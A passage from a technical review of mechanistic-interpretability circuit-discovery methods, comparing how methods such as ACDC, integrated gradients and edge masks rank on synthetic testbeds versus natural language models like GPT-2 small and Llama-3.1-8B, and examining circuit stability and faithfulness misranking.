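Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that this happens because integrated gradients ranks each edge separately, so the selected edges may not connect into a working path. If so, the way researchers build circuits from scores may matter more in models with more edges. Elimadi found that requiring circuits to stay connected improved their faithfulness in GPT-2 small, so small models can have this problem too.

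Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, but their comparison is weaker. They created 100 datasets by sampling prompts with replacement from the original one, and extracted a circuit from each. On IOI, the average overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in the base Llama model. But the Llama circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-2 small, so the Llama result is little evidence about whether circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour would be stable.

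When Méloux and colleagues generated new prompts instead of resampling the old ones, the base Llama model's circuits disagreed with the full model on only 15% of IOI prompts. The circuits' overlap was 0.86, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 0.88. The instruction-trained version's circuits had an overlap of 0.76 and disagreed with the full model on 22% of prompts. At least for the base model, most of the apparent effect of model size disappears when the circuits match the full model more often.

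The subject-verb results are even less comparable. GPT-2 small has an overlap of 1.00, but its circuit has only one edge. The Llama circuits have around 25 edges and disagree with the full model on at least 75% of prompts in the resampling test.

These results suggest that the selected edges become less repeatable as the number of candidate edges grows, but they do not show that the circuits work less reliably. On the copying task, Pythia-1.4B's circuits shared far fewer edges with one another than Pythia-70M's did, yet they performed just as well on words from another run.

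### Scoring a method at every circuit size

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes and combine the results. Mueller and colleagues' *MIB* benchmark does this with two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, with circuit size measured as a share of the model's edges. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1:

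CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

A higher CPR means that the method finds circuits that perform the task well, and a CMD near 0 means that they match the full model. The difference matters when a circuit overshoots, as in this invented example:

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
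| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each area is the sum of the interval widths, each multiplied by the average of the values at the interval's ends. CPR is 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.33 + 0.55 = 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. CMD is 0.07 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.17. The overshoot offsets the poor performance of small circuits in CPR but counts as a further error in CMD.

Combining results across circuit sizes avoids the need for a single cut-off, but someone must still choose how much weight each size gets. Elimadi calculated the area under the two IOI curves on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to each doubling of circuit size. The standard model scored 0.87 and the adversarially trained one 0.60. If we calculate CPR from the same measurements, the order reverses: the standard model scores 0.94 and the adversarially trained one 0.96.

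The logarithmic scale gives small circuits more weight than CPR's scale does. In GPT-2 small, circuits of up to 1,000 edges take up about two thirds of the logarithmic scale but 3% of CPR's. Half of the weight in CPR goes to circuits with more than half of the model's edges, which few researchers would consider small enough to explain a behaviour.

### Voting, statistical tests and proofs

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much circuits change when the prompts are resampled. As a tentative minimum, they suggest an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. In their own resampling tests, only the one-edge GPT-2 circuit met this standard. The standard is harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit gives an overlap of 0.75, while replacing 100 edges in a 1,000-edge circuit gives 0.82.

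Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting at least three circuits and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Combining circuits raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but they attribute this gain to majority voting in one part of the paper and to taking the union of the circuits in another. A gain from the union would be less surprising, because a union contains more edges.

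Voting across runs could fail when there are many interchangeable routes. If ten edges can do the same job and each run picks one at random, three runs pick three different edges 72% of the time. None of the ten would then get two votes, so the final circuit would include none of them, even though every working circuit needs at least one.

The same risk applies to voting across groups of words, but it did not cause serious problems in the Pythia models. In the four models from 160 million parameters up, including edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only edges that appeared in all five. The stricter rule did much worse in larger models, keeping 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Requiring full agreement can therefore make a method appear to fail in larger models when a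 majority vote would work.

Statistical tests can show whether a proposed circuit meets a stated standard. Shi and colleagues introduced such tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which Bayat Makou and colleagues cite as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary. But Méloux and colleagues point out that the tests examine a circuit the researcher has already chosen. If several circuits are interchangeable, more than one may pass.

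Mathematical guarantees are stronger but also depend on the researcher's choices. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) developed automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Elimadi notes that such guarantees apply to an explicit set of inputs and a particular way of intervening on the model. For example, a proof that a circuit works when values from an altered prompt replace everything outside it would not show that the circuit works when the replacement values are zeros.

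## What results on small testbeds predict about larger models

If results on small testbeds predict results on larger models, the methods that best recover the testbeds' known circuits should also find the best circuits in naturally trained models. Two studies have run the same methods on both testbeds and naturally trained models of up to eight billion parameters.

### Testbeds that are too easy

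A testbed can distinguish between methods only if some of them make mistakes on it. Edge Pruning, the method that found small circuits in Code Llama-13B, recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly. ACDC also recovered two known circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. Perfect scores like these cannot show which method would do better on a language model.

The trained models in InterpBench are a harder test. Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on their 16 main models: ACDC, two versions of edge attribution patching (one with a single gradient and one with integrated gradients), and two versions of subnetwork probing. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask, over either whole components or single edges, that removes as much of the model as possible while keeping the behaviour.

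ACDC and integrated gradients did best, with no significant difference between them, and edge masks were a close third. ACDC beat component masks (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen component-mask score about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching with a single gradient also did poorly, possibly because SIIT models have very small gradients.

Earlier tests, mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. InterpBench gives a clearer result, but Gupta and colleagues limit this result to small models that perform algorithmic tasks.

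Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on their own 16 cases. They also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks. It learns a separate edge mask for each model without seeing the true circuit. The table shows three measures of success. One of them, CMD, is the distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best.

| Method | Mean AUROC | True edges found at the true circuit's size (median) | Mean CMD |
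|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 56% | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.949 | 58% | 0.054 |
| Single gradient | 0.896 | 59% | 0.168 |
| PGExplainer | 0.879 | 49% | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.847 | 47% | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.819 | 36% | 0.138 |

The best methods score close to the maximum AUROC on these testbeds, but even they find fewer than 60% of the true edges when they can choose no more edges than the true circuit has. The testbeds are therefore not too easy for testing exact circuit recovery.

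The single-gradient method did much better here than in the first study. Its median AUROC was 0.960, well above its mean, so it probably works on most models and fails badly on a few. If so, its rank depends on which models the testbed includes.

The AUROC ranking also depends on how many points make up the curve. The table uses every threshold available for each method. When Tan and colleagues measured all seven methods, including their own (described below), at the same ten circuit sizes, integrated gradients had the highest median and PGExplainer moved up from fifth to second.

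AUROC and CMD can also rank methods differently on the same models. Of the six methods in the table, edge masks rank fifth by AUROC but second by CMD, and the single-gradient method ranks third by AUROC but last by CMD. The rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A method can therefore seem to do well on a testbed and badly on a language model because researchers grade it by AUROC on the testbed and by CMD on the language model.

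### One testbed and four language models

Mueller and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2025, grading methods by AUROC on one semi-synthetic IOI model and by CMD on four natural models. Their tasks included IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple choice, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a harder part.

Some of their methods need a short explanation:

- **Integrated gradients over inputs** moves the token embeddings in steps from one prompt to the other. With five steps, it needs five passes.
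- **Integrated gradients over activations** takes the steps separately in each layer, so a 32-layer model needs 160 passes.
- **Component scoring** gives one score to a whole component and applies it to all the component's outgoing edges.
- **Information flow routes** keeps an edge if the sending component's output closely resembles the receiving component's input. It doesn't test what happens when the edge changes.
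- **Uniform gradient sampling** learns a mask over edges.

The table gives their results for IOI and for Llama on the ARC questions. Higher is better in the testbed column, and lower is better in the others.

| Method | Testbed (AUROC) | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Gemma-2-2B, IOI | Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | Llama, ARC Easy | Llama, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
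| Single gradient, altered-prompt values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Single gradient, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Component scoring, single gradient | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
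| Component scoring, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | – |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |

Seven methods, not counting random scores, have results for every model. The next table gives the rank correlation between their order on the testbed and their order on each natural model and task.

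| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.70 |
| Simple multiple choice | – | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ARC Easy | – | – | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ARC Challenge | – | – | – | 0.58 |

All the correlations are positive, so the testbed is somewhat informative. But with seven methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. The methods are also not independent, since six are variants of attribution patching.

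Agreement with the testbed is lowest for GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four natural models. If model size were the main reason that testbed results fail to carry over, agreement should have been highest for GPT-2 small.

GPT-2 small predicts results on the larger models better than the testbed does, at least on the same task. Its IOI ranking has a correlation of 0.96 with Llama's, although Llama has almost 70 times as many parameters. The comparison favours GPT-2 small because both rankings use CMD. Even with the same measure, the correlation between GPT-2 small's IOI ranking and Llama's falls to 0.67 when Llama is tested on ARC Easy and 0.70 on ARC Challenge.

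These results cover the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested in 2025. The learned scores from Arora and colleagues have since outperformed gradient methods on the same natural models, so the top of the ranking for those models has changed.

### Where the testbed and the language models agree

Scoring whole components with a single gradient does badly on the testbed, where it scores 0.30, and on natural models, where its circuits are much less faithful than those found by scoring edges. Using integrated gradients helps on the testbed and in nearly every test on natural models.

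Part of this weakness comes from how the benchmark counts circuit size. Including a component counts as including all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of components reaches the size limit quickly. The penalty is largest in small models. In a testbed with six layers of four heads each, a first-layer head has 67 of the 1,108 edges, or 6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first-layer head has 3,009 of about 1.6 million edges, or 0.2%. The low scores therefore don't prove that these methods pick the wrong components.

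On the ARC questions, component scoring barely beats random scores in Llama, even though Llama has a smaller size penalty than the other models. The testbed does not show this because it performs only IOI, and on that task component scoring works better in Llama than in GPT-2 small.

### A failure the testbed missed

Information flow routes and integrated gradients over inputs both score 0.71 on the testbed. On IOI in Llama, information flow routes scores 0.83 and integrated gradients over inputs scores 0.01, while random scores get 0.74. Someone who relied on the testbed could therefore choose a method that does worse than chance.

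On IOI, this method gets steadily worse as models get larger, with its score rising from 0.42 in GPT-2 small to 0.83 in Llama (lower is better). The pattern does not hold on other tasks. On simple multiple choice, the method scores 0.60 in Qwen, 0.62 in Gemma and 0.48 in Llama, and on arithmetic in Llama it scores 0.22. Model size alone cannot explain these results, because within Llama the method works fairly well on arithmetic and fails on IOI.

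The failure may occur because a language model does many things at once. In a testbed with one task, most of what a component writes to the residual stream concerns that task, so similarity between an output and a later input is a useful clue. In a language model, a head may write a large vector that resembles the stream but is unrelated to which name comes next. The method never compares the prompt with an altered one, so it cannot filter out such heads.

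A researcher could have discovered the problem in GPT-2 small, where information flow routes scored 0.42 on IOI, compared with 0.03 for integrated gradients.

### Rankings that reverse

Integrated gradients over activations scores highest on the testbed, at 0.81. In the three smaller natural models, it matches or beats the single-gradient method with altered-prompt values on every task. In Llama, it is better on arithmetic and equal on IOI, but worse on simple multiple choice (0.13 against 0.09) and much worse on both sets of ARC questions.

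Of the benchmark's results, this one most resembles a failure caused by model size, since all three losses occur in the largest model. On ARC Easy, the two methods tie at 0.04 in Gemma-2-2B but score 0.30 and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. However, Gemma and Llama come from different families, and Llama answers more of the questions correctly (93% compared with 79%). Comparing two sizes of Llama would show whether the difference comes from size.

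Six of the seven methods do better in Llama than in Gemma on IOI, but six of the seven do worse on ARC Easy. Researchers who tested only one of these tasks could conclude that localization gets easier or harder with scale, depending on which task they chose.

The ranking of the values used to replace removed activations reverses more consistently. On the testbed, the single-gradient method does better with average values (0.78) than with values from an altered prompt (0.73). On natural models, it does worse with average values in all 11 combinations of model and task. The difference is already large in GPT-2 small (0.29 against 0.03), so it doesn't require a large model.

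Mueller and colleagues expected altered-prompt values to do better because they also use such values to evaluate the circuits. A method does better when its scoring matches the test. The testbed compares the scores with the true circuit instead, so altered-prompt values have no such advantage there. The reversal therefore reflects the difference between the two evaluations more than the difference between the two kinds of model.

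InterpBench's other main finding about gradients was that integrated gradients beat a single gradient. In the natural models, this holds only on some tasks. Integrated gradients over inputs did better in four combinations of model and task, tied in four and did worse in three. All three losses were on multiple-choice questions.

### Exact patching below random

Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28 on the testbed, below random scores. It also did poorly in Qwen, with 0.49 on IOI and 0.36 on simple multiple choice (lower is better on these tasks). But on IOI in GPT-2 small, it had the best score of any method, 0.02. The testbed result was therefore consistent with the method's performance in Qwen but not with its performance in GPT-2 small.

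Mueller and colleagues suggest that the scores may be low because exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples. This is plausible for Qwen, which has about 180,000 edges by the formula given earlier, more than five times as many as GPT-2 small. It is less convincing for the testbed, where patching every edge should be quick because the model is so small.

Too few examples would also usually make a ranking closer to random, but 0.28 is well below both 0.5 and the 0.44 obtained with random scores. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72. The signs of the scores may be the problem. If patching the true edges produced large negative scores and the method ranked edges by signed score, the most important edges would come last. Ranking by absolute score would test this.

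ACDC also measures the exact effects of edges, and it had the highest mean AUROC on Tan and colleagues' 16 cases, so exact measurement itself is unlikely to be the problem. Mueller and colleagues also mention that exact patching scores each edge separately, a weakness that ACDC partly avoids.

Exact patching failed on a testbed like InterpBench but gave the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. This counts against the argument by Gupta and colleagues that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on state-of-the-art models. GPT-2 small is far from state of the art, but the example shows that a poor testbed score is not enough to rule a method out.

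A good AUROC on a testbed with a thousand edges also does not show that a method can run on a model with a million. For some methods, time or memory is the first limit in large models. Exact patching takes too long in the larger models, and uniform gradient sampling needs too much memory, so neither has results for Gemma or Llama.

### Using one measure for both kinds of model

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid comparing two different grades. They ran four methods on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in natural models. Three of these tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and acronym completion) use GPT-2 small. The fourth, completing docstrings (the documentation of Python functions), uses a four-layer model without MLPs.

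For each task, they made every circuit the same size as a reference circuit, either the known circuit or one that earlier researchers had found by hand. They then replaced everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, they counted answers with a valid later year. The table gives the averages.

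| Method | Ten testbeds | IOI | Greater-Than | Acronyms | Docstrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 98.2% | 85.6% | 99.8% | 33.1% | 37.2% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% | 85.5% | 36.0% |
| Single gradient | 86.7% | 90.5% | 95.8% | 84.3% | 27.9% |

Integrated gradients did best on the testbeds and on IOI, and almost matched the best method on Greater-Than. Edge masks came second on the testbeds but last on IOI and acronyms. Their 33.1% on acronyms may not be typical, because Geng and colleagues had to adapt the method to mask whole heads for that task.

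The single-gradient method's low testbed average comes from two of the ten models, on which its circuits agreed with the full model only 26% and 59% of the time. On the other eight, it averaged about 98%. This fits the gap between the method's mean and median AUROC in Tan and colleagues' results. Failures on two unusual programs are a poor basis for predicting how the method performs on language, and its scores on the GPT-2 small tasks were close to ACDC's.

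All of the natural models in this comparison are small, and the comparison uses nearly the same measure for them as for the testbeds. The rankings still differ between testbeds and natural models, and from one natural task to another. Testbed results can therefore mislead even without a difference in model size.

The low scores on docstrings show another difference, in how closely the reference circuit matches the full model. The known circuits in the ten testbeds agreed with the full model 97% to 100% of the time, but the hand-found docstring circuit agreed only 34% of the time. Several methods found circuits that agreed more often. On this task, a method that reproduced the reference circuit exactly would score well for overlap with it but badly for matching the model's behaviour.

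### A localizer that learns from known circuits

Testbeds can also serve as training data. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 25 semi-synthetic cases with known circuits and applied it to 16 new ones. This method, Graph Circuit Learning, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and an altered one, and calculate gradients on the clean prompt.
2. Describe each edge by what the sending component outputs on both prompts, what arrives at the receiving component, and the gradient at each end.
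3. Let edges exchange information with the edges that come directly before or after them in the model.
4. Combine the results over token positions and prompts, and predict how likely each edge is to be in the circuit.

None of the 16 new cases had the same program template or circuit as a training case, so the median AUROC of 0.946 shows that the network learned something that carries over to new programs. Without the exchange of information between edges, the median fell to 0.926. The exchange mattered more when the network could choose no more edges than the true circuit had. In that setting, removing it lowered the median share of true edges found from 46% to 30%.

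The test also included a small increase in size. The largest model in training had 262 edges, and the largest in the test had 1,520. The published averages cover all 16 cases, so they do not show whether accuracy fell on the larger ones.

Performance on the training cases sometimes poorly predicted performance even on other testbeds. Tan and colleagues tried 46 versions of their network and compared them by cross-validation, which trains on some of the 25 cases and tests on the rest. The version that ranked fourth, with an AUROC of 0.931, came last on the 16 new cases, with a median of 0.816. In that version, all components could exchange information with each other, which might make its predictions depend on how many components a model has. Its results also varied a lot with the random seed.

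Applying the network to a language model would involve several further changes. Its description of an edge relies on the path between components being exactly linear, which is true in these testbeds but not in most language models, because they use layer normalization. The version selected by cross-validation also treats each edge as a node in a new graph, which would have about 1.6 million nodes for Llama-3.1-8B.

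The network's training data could cause a more basic problem, because it includes only models in which the circuit clearly stands out from the rest. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models and leave tests on larger natural models to future work.

The network's circuits also preserved behaviour less well than you might expect from its AUROC. Its average CMD was 0.179, worse than any method in the first table above. Edge masks had a similar average precision, a measure of how well true edges rank near the top, but a CMD of 0.047. Because the network learned to recognize true edges rather than to preserve behaviour, as edge masks do, it would be at a disadvantage on a natural model, where only behaviour can be measured.

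### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers choose between circuits in natural models mainly by faithfulness, so a problem with faithfulness could affect every method. Geng and colleagues looked for cases of what they call misranking, where the more faithful of two circuits of the same size reproduces the model's answers less well on new prompts.

They scored faithfulness by the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. Suppose circuit A has a KL divergence of 0.10 and gives the model's answer on 98% of new prompts, while circuit B has a divergence of 0.08 but gives the model's answer on only 95%. B scores as more faithful, although A gives the model's answer more often.

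They first tested this without any localization method. They swapped between one edge and 75% of the edges in a reference circuit (heads, in the acronyms task) for others from outside it, then compared the resulting circuits. With replacement values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 5.7% of the pairs of circuits in natural models and 3.1% in the testbeds. Misranking occurred in all 14 tasks, so the testbeds also revealed the problem.

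Then they compared circuits that real localization methods had found. Pairs always came from the same method and task.

| Replacement values | Faithfulness measure | Misranked, natural models | Misranked, testbeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other prompts | KL divergence | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| From other prompts | Logit difference | 16.4% | 21.7% |
| From other prompts | Probability difference | 17.6% | 7.4% |
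| Averages | KL divergence | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | KL divergence | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Misranking was more common in the natural models than in the testbeds when measured by KL divergence, whichever values replaced the removed ones, but it was more common in the testbeds when measured by logit difference with replacement values from other prompts. Geng and colleagues do not attribute the difference to model size, because the tasks, circuits and number of ties also differ.

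The misranking rate for integrated gradients was 2.5% in the testbeds and 24.4% in the natural models. Ties alone could account for much of this difference. On seven of the ten testbeds, the circuits from integrated gradients all matched the full model's answers 100% of the time. Faithfulness cannot misrank two circuits that tie, but the pair still counts in the total, which lowers the misranking rate. The low rate on the testbeds, like the perfect scores on Tracr circuits, may mean only that the test was too easy.

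Most misranked pairs were also close. With replacement values from other prompts and KL divergence, the median loss from choosing the worse circuit was 0.67 percentage points in the natural models. On a task like IOI, which has one answer per prompt, this is two answers out of 300 (100 prompts, each tested with replacement values from three others). A different sample of prompts could easily reverse the order of such circuits. The loss was five points or more in only 36 of the 959 misrankings in the natural models and 2 of the 1,310 in the testbeds.

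The misranking rates for zeros and averages are harder to interpret because Geng and colleagues always used values from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. If the other circuit scores higher on faithfulness with zeros, the two kinds of ablation disagree, but this doesn't establish which is right. The disagreement can be large, as with the edited Greater-Than circuits, where the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with values from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros.

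Geng and colleagues think misranking happens because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit can then score well because it handles these unusual inputs well. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs, excluding those with differences below half a point and those in which the worse circuit had higher faithfulness on only one of two sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the full model's values on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether the better circuit now had higher faithfulness.

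Restoring groups of connections worked for 96 of the 100 pairs (49 of 50 in natural models and 47 of 50 in testbeds). In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The similar success rates suggest that the same mechanism operates in both kinds of model.

However, the search tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, and some sets covered 80% of the groups, which brings both circuits much closer to the full model. Each successful set also had to work on new prompts, so luck is a less likely explanation. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring values turns a right preference into a wrong one.
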